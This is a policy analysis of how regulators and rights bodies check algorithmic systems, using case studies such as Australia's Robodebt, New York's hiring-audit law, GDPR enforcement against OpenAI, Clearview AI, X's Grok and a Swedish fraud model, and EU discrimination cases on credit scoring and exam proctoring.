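Small and medium-sized firms may supply the same elements in a simplified way, on a form that the European Commission has to draw up. The European Parliament and Council reason that firms that have just outgrown this category face similar burdens, so the Digital Omnibus extends the Act's relief for small firms, where appropriate, to these "small mid-caps", which can have up to 749 employees. Even a much smaller firm can easily sell a CV-screening tool that ranks hundreds of thousands of applicants, so the simplified file may describe a system that affects as many people as a large company's system does.

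### Who checks the file before sale

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system in any Annex III field except biometrics assesses its own system, with no outside check. It checks its own quality management, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements and confirms that the development process matches the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, need an outside certifier unless they have fully applied the EU's official technical standards or specifications.

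The first outsider to read the file on a fraud model may be an official handling a complaint, perhaps years after the model went into use.

A provider can avoid most of this if it concludes under Article 6(3) that its tool is not high-risk. The tool must pose no significant risk, and it must either perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human review, or only prepare for an assessment. A tool that converts CVs into a common format would probably qualify.

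The exemption is never available for a system that profiles people, that is, uses personal data to evaluate characteristics such as their reliability, finances or performance at work. A lawyer can apply this rule from a description of the tool alone. Software that ranks job applicants or scores individual claimants for fraud almost certainly profiles them, so its provider cannot claim the exemption.

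A provider that claims the exemption from the high-risk rules must write down its reasons before sale and give them to the authorities on request, but its shorter entry in the public database shows only that it claimed the exemption, not why. If a market surveillance authority disagrees, it can order the provider to comply with the rules, and it can fine a provider that misclassified the tool to avoid them.

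### What a reader without technical training can check

| Subject | What a lawyer or caseworker can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the agency uses the system for the purpose described | Whether the design serves that purpose |
| Data sources | Which country, years and population the data cover | Whether the data are accurate |
| Tests | Whether the provider tested each protected group, when, and on which version | Whether the test data resemble the people now being scored |
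| Measure | Which measure the provider reported, and its reasons | Whether another measure would reveal a gap |
| Human oversight | Whether staff have the time and authority described | How often they depart from the score, unless the logs record it |

The reader needs a source that the provider did not write to find contradictions. Suppose a provider describes its fraud score as a way to order the queue of claims, with a caseworker reviewing every flag, but the agency's staff instructions tell caseworkers to refuse any claim above 80 points unless a manager objects. Anyone who reads both texts can see that the agency is not using the system as described. Contracts, complaint files and refusal letters allow similar comparisons.

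The items in the last column need data and usually a statistician. A provider may report, correctly, that its CV tool was right about 94% of 5,000 test applicants. If those applicants were all recent graduates, the figure is a poor guide to how the tool treats people in their fifties. The reader can ask who the test applicants were, but needs the employer's records to check whether they resemble current applicants.

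### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering overpaid benefits used no machine learning. From 2016, software at Centrelink, the benefits service of the Department of Human Services, compared the income people had reported while on benefits with the income employers had reported to the tax office. If someone did not explain a difference, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment and calculated a debt. One woman left a job in November 2010 and then claimed benefits. The tax data showed her working there all year, so the software counted wages for months when she had none and calculated a debt of A$5,874.53. The department later reduced it to zero.

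Under the old process, compliance officers investigated about 20,000 of the highest-risk cases a year and could order employers to supply pay records. The department planned about 783,000 cases for 2016–17. It saved labour partly by leaving people to find the pay records themselves.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman told the Parliament of Australia, in answer to a question, that it received 331 complaints about these debts between November 2016 and March 2017. It opened an inquiry on its own initiative in January. In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn (2017), listed his sources as complaints, meetings with community groups and other oversight bodies, a site visit, and the department's briefings and documents.

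Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate, given the information the department held. This was true in the narrow sense that the software did the sums correctly. But his report also contains strong evidence that many debts were wrong:

- The department's own guideline allowed averaging only after staff had tried every other way to find the actual income, and warned that it could give wrong results for people who had worked part of the year. The new system averaged whenever someone did not reply.
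- The department had not modelled how many debts were too high.
- Five complainants whose cases Glenn described owed A$16,211 between them by the software's calculation, but only A$1,210 after reassessment.

People who complain are not a representative sample, but a 93% reduction was a good reason to draw one, and Glenn advised the department to do so.

He also found it reassuring that about 20% of the people contacted owed nothing, much as under the manual process. That figure covers only people who supplied an explanation. In a 2015 trial, 60% did not contact the department after its first letter. Under the full scheme, people who did not respond received a debt based on averaged income, and nobody knew how many of those debts were wrong.

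Whether averaging was lawful was a separate question that took no technical knowledge to answer. Emails in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) show how the Ombudsman's office came to depend on the government's account. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In January 2017, during the inquiry, a lawyer there replied to a general question about using averaging as a last resort. She said it was lawful, but noted that she had no details of the data.

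On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked for any legal advice on averaging, past or present. The lawyer thought the request covered the 2014 advice, but the department sent only the new one. The office got the old advice because its staff noticed a passage in a 2015 briefing for ministers, which Human Services had handed over in January, saying that the scheme would need a change in the law. They cited the passage and asked for the advice behind it, along with any related records. On 1 March Social Services sent both advices, saying that Human Services had since adjusted the process and that the legal concern no longer applied.

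The Royal Commission into Robodebt, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found this explanation false. It also found that officials had deliberately withheld the instructions given to the lawyers. Those instructions would have shown that the 2014 advice was about the scheme as it later ran. In 2026 the anti-corruption commission found that a deputy secretary had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, but cleared another official whom the Royal Commission had also blamed.

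The Ombudsman's staff were also short of time. On 30 January 2017 a Human Services official told colleagues that they had a chance to "effectively co-write the report" because the Ombudsman's office was under so much pressure that it could copy and paste their suggested wording.

The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that the Ombudsman's inquiry "did more harm than good" because it helped the scheme's supporters deflect criticism. The Commission faulted Glenn for taking none of the steps that could have settled whether the scheme was legal. It also said that leaving the question unsettled should not have stopped him from including a draft passage on it.

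Other checks besides the Ombudsman failed. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) also examines the roles of government lawyers, the administrative tribunal and the information commissioner. On 8 March 2017, a month before Glenn's report appeared, a tribunal member decided that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt. The department's lawyers advised against an appeal, and the department kept averaging income.

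In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported significant progress on the eight recommendations from 2017, none of which concerned the legality of averaging. Five months later the Solicitor-General advised the government that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The government eventually cancelled the debts and repaid the money. By then the scheme had taken more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*.

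### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is stricter than the AI Act in one respect, because it requires independent testing. Employers that use automated tools to hire or promote people in the city must commission a bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and divides each rate by the highest one. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the audits measure only this type of bias, and only by race and gender. They would not help a 56-year-old who suspected age discrimination, like the applicant in Cork.

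The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's public auditor, published a review of two years of enforcement and called it ineffective. The department had checked the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's auditors, who had no better access to the tools, checked the same documents and found at least 17 potential problems. These were not proven violations, and one company may account for several.

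The Comptroller criticised the department for not using expertise the city already had, because its staff had neither consulted the Office of Technology and Innovation nor used the department's own enforcement workbook. DLA Piper does not list the 17 problems by type, so it is unclear how many a careful clerk with the workbook could have found.

The department relied on complaints to find other violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. It accepted most of the auditors' recommendations and agreed to interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

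Checking published audits does not identify employers that should have published one but did not. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, which it does only if they rely on the tool alone, weigh its output above every other criterion or use it to overrule a human judgement. Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for every public audit and by November 2024 had found 44 reports, covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one. Many of the others may be exempt, but an outsider cannot tell which.

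The city has a similar problem with its own software. In a later audit, the Comptroller noted that the city relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they used (City & State, 2026).

### The case for relying on documents

Documents are quicker to check than the systems they describe. A lawyer can read a technical file in a few days, while the Dutch inspectors took ten months to examine the probation service's tools. Having to describe its tests may also make a provider realize that it never ran them.

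Written statements also create liability. Under the AI Act, a company that gives a market surveillance authority or a certifier incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover. This penalty does not cover a false answer sent directly to an ombudsman, so a body that cannot impose penalties itself benefits from sending its questions through the authority. Each member state decides whether, and to what extent, its public authorities can be fined.

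Product safety law has worked this way for decades. Manufacturers of most household electrical goods assess their own products and sign their own declarations, and authorities check a sample afterwards.

New York's experience supports the argument about cost, but only if the regulator checks the documents properly. The published audits contained signs of trouble, but the city department missed nearly all of them because it did not follow its own procedure. Cheap but poor document checks may be worse than none, because companies can point to the clean result.

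The argument about liability is weaker. The anti-corruption commission established that an official had misled the Ombudsman, but only nine years after the event and without the admissible evidence needed to prosecute. In New York, a daily fine of $1,500 can't worry many employers if the department finds only one problem in two years.

An inspector who doubts the paperwork for a kettle can buy one and test it in a laboratory, but nobody can buy a fraud-detection model that only one agency uses. The inspector also has precise limits to test the kettle against, whereas the standards meant to give providers technical solutions for complying with the AI Act are late, as the European Parliament and Council acknowledge in the Omnibus. A declaration about an AI system deserves similar trust to a product safety declaration only if an authority can and does test some of the systems itself.

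### Which failures needed specialists

| Failure | What would have prevented it | Specialist needed |
|---|---|---|
| The Ombudsman accepted a false account of the 2014 legal advice | The lawyers' instructions and a dated record of any change to the scheme | None |
| Averaging became routine despite the guideline | A finding based on the guideline that Glenn quoted | None |
| Nobody knew how many debts were wrong | Recalculating a random sample from pay records | Statistician, briefly |
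| The city found one problem in 32 companies' audits | Its own workbook and a call to its technology office | Possibly, for some of the 17 |
| Employers published no audit | Inspections of how employers hire | None at first |
| Nobody checked whether published ratios were correct | Applicant records from the employers | Statistician |

In the Robodebt case, the Ombudsman's office needed the instructions that the lawyers had received in 2014, and a machine-learning specialist would have made little difference. The office's second request was broad enough to cover the instructions, but Social Services left them out. A formal notice would have been harder to sidestep. The lawyer at Social Services had told her colleagues that the office's first request was only informal, and that a formal notice would leave very limited grounds for withholding anything.

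A rights body that receives a provider's test report should also ask for the instructions given to the testers, the complete results and any earlier versions of the report, because a summary may leave out tests that went badly. It should then check that everything has arrived.

Checking a sample of Robodebt debts would have been a modest project. If the department or the Ombudsman had drawn 400 debts at random and asked caseworkers to recalculate them from pay records, they could have estimated the share of wrong debts to within about five percentage points. The difficult part would have been getting the records from employers, but the department already had the legal power to demand them.

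## What went wrong in data protection enforcement

A careful lawyer or clerk could have prevented most of the failures in Robodebt and in New York's hiring audits. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers more cases to compare and is the closest precedent for how the AI Act divides oversight. Since May 2018, every EU country has enforced the GDPR through its own authority, and those authorities have had very unequal resources.

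### The one-stop-shop

A company such as Google handles personal data from every member state at once, so every national authority could investigate the same conduct and reach a different result. To avoid this, the GDPR gives each cross-border case to one lead authority, in the country where the company has its main or only establishment in the EU. This arrangement is called the one-stop-shop, and a case goes through it in four steps:

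1. The lead authority investigates and writes a draft decision.
2. It sends the draft to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object.
3. If it rejects a serious objection, the national authorities settle the dispute by vote in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).
4. The lead authority issues the final decision, which must follow the board's ruling.

A company with no base in the EU has no lead authority, so each national authority can act against it separately. Public bodies answer only to the authority of their own country, so a welfare agency's fraud model never goes through the one-stop-shop. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, lists the exceptions that let another authority act in a cross-border case. That authority can take urgent provisional measures, handle a complaint that affects only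 people in its own country, or step in when the lead authority declines the case.

Cases were concentrated in Ireland because Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok have their European headquarters there. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) attributes this to Irish corporate tax. ICCL found that 87% of the cross-border complaints that reached the Irish Data Protection Commission concerned eight companies. The Irish authority closed 83% of such complaints by "amicable resolution", a settlement between the person and the company, instead of a full investigation.

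By January 2023, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had investigated and decided only eight cross-border cases, against 60 for Germany's authorities. The European Data Protection Board overruled six of the eight because other authorities wanted tougher action. Six cases are too few for a reliable statistic, but only one other country's authority had ever been overruled, and only once.

Ireland has fined more heavily since. Its €530 million fine on TikTok made up almost half of all GDPR fines recorded in 2025, and in September 2026 it fined Google €403 million, according to Euronews' *Another Big Tech fine* (2026). However, PPC Land quotes the privacy group noyb as saying that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of its fines on major companies, and notes that billions are under appeal. In June 2026 the Irish authority was also reconsidering its ban on TikTok's data transfers after a court ruling,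 according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

### Italy's fine on OpenAI

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation on its own initiative after press reports, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). OpenAI had no base in the EU, so Italy was free to act. Within ten days the Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italians' data, and OpenAI suspended the service there. In April the Garante lifted the ban and ordered a set of changes, including a public information campaign.

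The full case took much longer. The Garante brought formal charges in January 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million that November. It found that the company had no valid legal basis for training its models on personal data, had not properly informed users, lacked age checks, and had not reported the data breach or run the campaign. The regulator also ordered OpenAI to run six months of advertising across the Italian media.

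The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Italian decision against OpenAI in full on 18 March 2026 without examining any of the findings. OpenAI had founded an Irish subsidiary four days after the fault, and the Irish authority recognised it as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a case moves to the new lead authority when a company acquires an EU base during the proceedings, unless the old authority has already issued its final decision. Italy issued its final decision nine months after the Irish recognition.

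The Garante had argued that it kept jurisdiction over breaches that had ended by February 2024. The court answered that someone would then have to decide what kind of breach had occurred before anyone could know which authority was competent, and only the competent authority can decide that. The court also noted that the other national authorities with open cases on OpenAI had sent their files to Dublin.

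The Garante might have kept its fine, at least on this point, if it had finished within eleven months of the fault, though that would have been quick for a case about how a company trained a language model. PPC Land's detailed timeline lists no formal step between April and October 2023. It isn't clear whether the Garante was short of staff in those six months or had more urgent work.

The ruling also gives companies under investigation an obvious tactic, which is to open an office in another member state and move their case there. The court made no finding that OpenAI intended this. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), the annulled fine was the only one that any authority had imposed under the GDPR over the launch of a generative AI product. The Irish authority is now responsible for the Garante's allegations, and ADVANT Nctm presumes that it will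 take them up.

### The fines on Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, copies photographs of faces from the internet and sells a tool for searching them, mainly to police forces. In May 2021 campaigners filed complaints with five European authorities. All five found the practice unlawful, and each fined the company, ordered it to delete data, or both, according to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*. France later added a penalty because Clearview had disobeyed its order.

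Clearview AI ignored about €100 million in fines, according to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* (2025). Privacy International had described the company's database as containing more than 10 billion faces, and by October 2025 Clearview said it had collected more than 60 billion images.

The authorities did not need to examine Clearview's software for this case, because the company markets its tool by the number of photographs it has gathered. They had trouble collecting the fines, because Clearview has no European base and European regulators can't seize assets in New York themselves.

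In October 2025 noyb tried another approach, filing a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview AI and its managers. Austrian law makes some data protection breaches a crime, so executives could face personal liability and even prison (Reuters, *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations*, 2025). An executive who wants to visit Europe may be easier to reach than a company with no presence there.

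In Britain, the courts were still considering whether British law applied to Clearview more than four years after the regulator fined it. The Information Commissioner's Office imposed the £7.5 million fine in May 2022. A tribunal overturned it in 2023 because the company's customers were foreign law enforcement bodies, and a higher tribunal ruled for the regulator in 2025. The Court of Appeal took up the case in October 2026, with the territorial scope of the GDPR as the main issue, according to *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope* (Crane, 2026). The law can apply to foreign companies that monitor people's behaviour, and Clearview argues that its tool does not. It also says that an order to delete the data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026).

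### Sweden's fraud model

In 2013 Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, introduced a machine-learning system that gave benefit claimants a risk score, with a high score triggering an investigation. The agency used it on parents who claim for days at home with a sick child. In November 2024 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that the system wrongly singled out women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without degrees, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. It was also poor at finding men and rich people who had committed fraud.

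Journalists had done an outcome test before Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened a case. IMY wrote to the agency on 19 June 2025, almost seven months after the journalists' article, and cited the article as a reason for its interest. The letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), contains questions that any lawyer could have drafted: which personal data the agency used, about whom, for what purpose, and how any algorithm worked. IMY also requested the data protection impact assessment, the risk analysis that the GDPR requires before risky processing starts. It did not request outcome figures, code or a test, though it said that more precise questions would follow.

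The agency replied on 5 September that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier, which was some weeks after IMY's letter. IMY closed the case on 18 November in a two-page decision, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), because the processing it had meant to examine was over and the agency had no plans to resume it. One lawyer made the decision, another presented the case, and an IT security specialist took part at the end.

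IMY had the power to continue the case. Its letter had reminded the agency that it must hand over everything IMY needs, and had mentioned reprimands and fines. Regulators can also act on a breach after it has stopped, as Italy did when it charged OpenAI over past conduct. IMY's decision to close the case is defensible if its staff had current risks to deal with. But the parents whom the model had wrongly flagged over the years got no finding, and other agencies with similar models learned nothing about whether theirs are lawful.

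This could also count as a success that took IMY little effort, since a machine-learning system that had run for twelve years ended soon after a three-page letter from the regulator. The agency told Computer Weekly that it had withdrawn the model to check whether it complied with the AI Act, and that absence data from employers now made it less necessary. IMY's letter may also have contributed, but there is no way to tell how much.

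### Ireland and Grok

Grok, xAI's family of AI models, answers users' questions on the social network X. X has its EU base in Dublin, so the Irish data protection authority leads its oversight.

In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission used a power it had never used before, asking the High Court to stop X from training Grok on European users' data. X quickly stopped, and a month later it agreed to make the halt permanent, according to The Record's *European data privacy watchdog closes case against X over its Grok AI*. This left open whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train the models, and the Data Protection Commission (2025) began an inquiry into that question in April 2025.

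In late 2025 and early 2026, X users found that they could have Grok undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that this produced at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children. In February 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened another inquiry into whether X had a legal basis, had built data protection into the design and had carried out an impact assessment.

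A clerk can establish whether X wrote an impact assessment and when. Judging whether the safeguards were good enough takes someone with the technical skill to know what filters other image generators use and to try to get past Grok's. Some problems can be found by reading alone. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, examined the yearly risk reports that X must publish under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. She found that none of the three so far had assessed Grok, and that one had rated the spread of child abuse images as a low risk. The European Commission is also investigating X under that law.

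Neither Irish inquiry appears to have reached a decision yet. The one on training data has been open for almost twenty months, and the authority has not explained why.

Meanwhile, Ireland's Data Protection Commission gets results by talking to companies. In November 2026 X confirmed that, after a request from the commission, it had stopped training on information about other people gathered by its AI agent, Grok Bot (EconoTimes, *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, 2026). On 4 December the commission announced that several companies had dropped plans to train AI on people's private messages (Data Protection Commission, *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools and AI model*, 2026). This approach probably protected more people than a fine would have, and much sooner.

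The statement does not name the companies, so outsiders cannot hold them to their promise. The authority says it will make sure they keep it. To check that a company has left private messages out of its training data, the authority would need specialists to inspect the data or the code that selects it, or else it would have to rely on the company's word.

### A technical finding that survived appeal

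France's authority, the CNIL, had one of the largest technical teams in Brave's 2020 count. In December 2020 it fined two Google companies a total of €100 million. Its inspectors had opened Google's French search page and found that it placed advertising cookies, small files that track a browser, before the user agreed to anything. Google appealed, arguing in part that the case belonged to Ireland. The Council of State, France's highest administrative court, upheld the fine in January 2022.

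The CNIL won on jurisdiction because the rules on cookies come from a separate law, the ePrivacy Directive, which has no one-stop-shop. The technical evidence came from a simple black-box test that required nothing from Google and that anybody with a browser could repeat. An authority could test a public chatbot or an online CV tool in the same way, but not a fraud score that runs inside a government agency.

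### Causes of failure

| Case | Result | Main cause | Would more specialists have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and OpenAI | Court annulled the €15 million fine | Jurisdiction | Only by finishing nine months sooner |
| Clearview AI | Findings in five countries, fines unpaid | Jurisdiction and collection | No |
| Sweden's fraud model | Closed without a finding | The authority's choice to stop | Perhaps, if they had tested the model before its withdrawal |
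| Ireland and Grok, 2024 | X stopped the training | Success through urgent court action | No need |
| Ireland and Grok, since 2025 | No decision yet | Unknown | Probably, on safeguards |
| France and Google | Fine upheld | Success through simple evidence and clear jurisdiction | The CNIL already had them |

No court rejected a technical finding in any of the failures. Italy and the Clearview authorities would have had the same trouble even with a full laboratory. Hiring data scientists in response would have addressed a shortage of technical expertise, which Italy, at least, did not have.

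The sample is small, however, and biased, because it includes only well-known cases that authorities opened against well-known organisations. A shortage of specialists mostly shows up in cases that are never opened, because an office that can't examine a model has little reason to open a case about it. Officials at some authorities told FRA that complaints crowded out their own investigations, and those authorities do not appear in any list of annulled fines.

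The Garante, IMY and the Irish authority in its 2026 inquiry all acted after press reports, and the Clearview cases came from campaigners' complaints. In Sweden the model had been running for eleven years when the journalists published. An authority with a statistician and the habit of requesting outcome figures could have found the pattern earlier, so a lack of technical staff may well have delayed the case, even if it did not decide how the case ended.

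Several officials interviewed by FRA found it hard to assess the electronic evidence they collected. Others wanted the power to widen an investigation when they found something new, or to investigate under a concealed identity. In many member states, the organisation under investigation has no duty to cooperate. An expert can help assess evidence, but only a change in the law would solve the other problems.

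Procedural rules alone can also stall enforcement. Portugal's data protection authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025, carried out 244 inspections and started 88 penalty proceedings, but imposed only two fines, totalling €47,000. According to PPC Land, which draws on the authority's annual report, the accused must submit paper originals and duplicates, which staff then scan and return. The authority has asked parliament to change the procedure. Inspections can lead to corrections without a penalty, so the authority may have achieved more than the two fines. But if an audit found bias in a Portuguese company's hiring tool, any penalty case would join the same backlog.

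FRA's interviewees said that people and companies increasingly challenge the authorities' decisions in court, and that defending them takes a lot of money and staff time. A small authority that fines a large company should expect to spend more on the lawsuit than on the investigation, which may be one reason to prefer a reprimand.

### Deadlines from April 2027

In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation on procedure in cross-border GDPR cases, which applies from April 2027. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, and up to 12 more in the most complex cases. Cases without much dispute can go through a simpler form of cooperation with a 12-month limit. The regulation also harmonises the conditions for accepting a complaint and the rights of both sides to be heard.

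If the limits had already applied, the Irish inquiry into Grok's training data would have been due in July 2026, or in July 2027 with the full extension. The limits could therefore speed up the Irish regulator's largest cases, though not dramatically.

Deadlines may be a heavier burden for small authorities, some of which lead many cases. By ICCL's count, Estonia issued 19 final cross-border decisions after investigations from 2018 to 2022, Cyprus 16 and Malta 11, compared with Ireland's eight. The Estonian, Cypriot and Maltese authorities each had a budget of less than €1 million in 2022. Most of their cases were presumably simpler than an inquiry into Meta, but the same deadlines apply to all.

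The Dutch justice inspectorate needed ten months to examine the probation service's tools. If a small data protection authority leading a case on a CV-ranking tool took as long to inspect the code, it would have five months left before its deadline to hear the company and write the decision. An office with one specialist could not run two such cases at once. A document review would easily fit the deadline, so the authority would be tempted to do that instead.

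Authorities that don't lead a case have a tighter limit. The GDPR gives them four weeks to object to a draft decision and two weeks to object to a revised one, and if they miss the deadline they are treated as agreeing. A small office that receives 80 pages on how a company trained its model would have to find an expert, understand the problem and write a reasoned objection within four weeks. Most small offices probably won't object unless a larger authority does so first.

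The new deadlines do not cover purely national cases, such as those on welfare, police or tax systems. An understaffed authority will naturally put work with a deadline ahead of work without one, such as an audit of its own government's fraud model.

### Which lessons apply to the AI Act

The AI Act has no general one-stop-shop. Any market surveillance authority can act against a system on its own market, wherever the company is based. If the problem extends beyond its borders, the authority must inform the European Commission and the other member states. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a banned practice. If nobody objects, every member state must take matching measures.

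Under the AI Act, Estonia can act against a hiring-tool provider based in Dublin without waiting for Ireland, so the provider can't count on Irish regulators to decide for every country. But Estonia's finding must convince the 26 other member states and the Commission. Under the GDPR, a small authority could leave the difficult technical work to the lead authority. If it acts first under the AI Act, it needs evidence that can withstand challenges from a well-funded provider and any government that takes the provider's side.

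Cases about the largest AI companies' products will again pile up in one office, this time in Brussels instead of Dublin. The AI Office, which is already short of staff, has exclusive supervision of Grok on X and would also have it for ChatGPT. A takeover can also move supervision to the AI Office, so a national authority in the middle of an investigation could face the same defence that OpenAI raised in Rome.

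The AI Act deals with part of the Clearview problem. Foreign providers of high-risk systems must appoint a representative in the EU, and authorities can act against the customers who use a system as well as the company that sells it. The Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet. But it covers only systems sold or used in the EU, or whose results are used there. A firm that copies European faces and sells only to police forces elsewhere may therefore be outside the Act, even though the GDPR can reach it because it holds data about Europeans.

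What happened in Sweden could happen in much the same way under the AI Act, because a public agency can still switch off a model when a supervisor writes to it, and the supervisor can still close the case. The Act does make evidence harder to lose, since providers must keep the technical documentation of a high-risk system for ten years. But an agency has to keep the logs for only six months, unless other law requires more, and IMY took longer than that to write its first letter. If a supervisor moved at the same speed after a newspaper report, the agency could already have lawfully deleted every log from the period the journalists described.

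A Swedish government inquiry has proposed making IMY a market surveillance authority for several uses of AI, including law enforcement, according to Försäkringskassan's consultation response, *Betänkandet Anpassningar till AI-förordningen* (2026). If parliament agrees, IMY, which closed the fraud-model case in two pages, will be able to order tests on some systems and take them out of use.

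## What bodies without machine-learning staff can do themselves

When Sweden's data protection authority asked the social insurance agency how its fraud model worked, the agency switched the model off and the case ended without a finding. In a discrimination case, an organisation has more to lose by not explaining a system it uses, because the burden of proof can shift to the organisation. A body with no data scientists can therefore win if the organisation has no good explanation.

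### How the burden of proof shifts

In most civil cases, whoever makes a claim has to prove it. Discrimination law departs from this because the employer, landlord or agency usually holds the evidence. The rule is in the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 and the other main equality directives, and it works in four steps:

1. The claimant names a protected characteristic, such as age or ethnic origin, and the disadvantage she suffered.
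2. She establishes facts that allow a court or equality body to presume discrimination. She does not have to prove it.
3. The respondent, the organisation she complains about, must then prove that it did not discriminate. It can show that something else caused the result or, if the claim is about indirect discrimination, that the rule is justified.
4. If the respondent's evidence falls short, the claimant wins.

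None of these steps is specific to software. The Supreme Court of Finland followed the same order in *KKO:2018:39* (2018), a case about obesity. It identified the protected ground, asked whether there was a presumption of discrimination and whether the company had rebutted it, and only then considered compensation.

Suppose that, in the case of the 56-year-old applicant in Cork, the retailer's records show that the software shortlisted 90 of 600 applicants under 50 (15%) and 6 of 120 older ones (5%). That is probably enough for the second step. The retailer replies that the software does not use age, but this does not explain the gap, because a graduation year reveals a person's age almost as well. If the software's supplier cites trade secrets and refuses to tell the retailer more, the retailer has nothing to offer at the third step.

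The EU's Court of Justice developed this reasoning long before employers used machine learning to manage staff. In a 1989 case about the Danish manufacturer Danfoss, it ruled that the employer had to prove its pay system did not discriminate, because women earned less on average and the system was too opaque for anyone to tell why. In 2012 it considered the case of Galina Meister, whom a German company had twice rejected for a software job without an interview or a reason. It ruled that she had no right to see the successful candidate's file, but that the national court hearing her case could count the company's refusal to disclose anything as one of the facts that suggest discrimination. Such a refusal can therefore strengthen a case that has other support, but is unlikely to be enough on its own.

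### A credit score in Finland

In July 2015, a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties from a thinly populated rural area tried to buy building materials online on credit. The lender, Svea Ekonomi, refused him. It first told him that it did not have to justify its decision, then that the refusal was based on a score from an outside service, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*. He went to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year.

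One loan applicant had no record of missed payments, so a credit-scoring service relied on where he lived, his sex, his age and his mother tongue. The service worked out how common bad credit records were in each group and gave points accordingly. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. Nobody asked about his income. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish.

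After failing to settle the case, the Ombudsman took it to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. On 21 March 2018, the tribunal prohibited the practice and set a fine of €100,000, which the company would owe only if it disobeyed. According to Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring*, the tribunal found that the practice was direct multiple discrimination. The company objected that no outside body should define its lending criteria and announced an appeal, but never filed one.

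The Ombudsman hardly needed the burden of proof to shift, because the scoring method was itself the proof once the inquiry had established the factors and the points. A lawyer could test the method by changing one answer at a time. Finding out how the score worked was the slow part. Finland's data protection ombudsman separately ordered the company to explain the logic of its automated decisions to the applicant, according to EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*. The financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, has since reminded banks that they are responsible for lawful lending even when they buy their scores from someone else.

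Equality bodies in other countries could not simply bring the same case. Finland's law protects "other personal characteristics" as well as the usual grounds, which helped a man who lost points for his address and his language. EU law bans age discrimination only in work and training, and it does not ban discrimination against people for living in the countryside. In a country that does no more than EU law requires, his only solid argument would have been sex discrimination.

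### Exam software in Amsterdam

Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, took her exams at home during the pandemic. The university used Proctorio, a program that checks through the webcam whether a face is present. It often failed to detect hers, logged her out and made her start again, and she ended up taking exams with a lamp shining in her face, according to Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023).

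In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, announced that somebody had for the first time substantiated a suspicion of discrimination by an algorithm. The complainant could not examine the software, but the Institute relied on EU case law that allows a person in that position to use more general data. It was enough that both sides agreed the software had given her trouble and that published research showed face detection generally works less well on people with darker skin.

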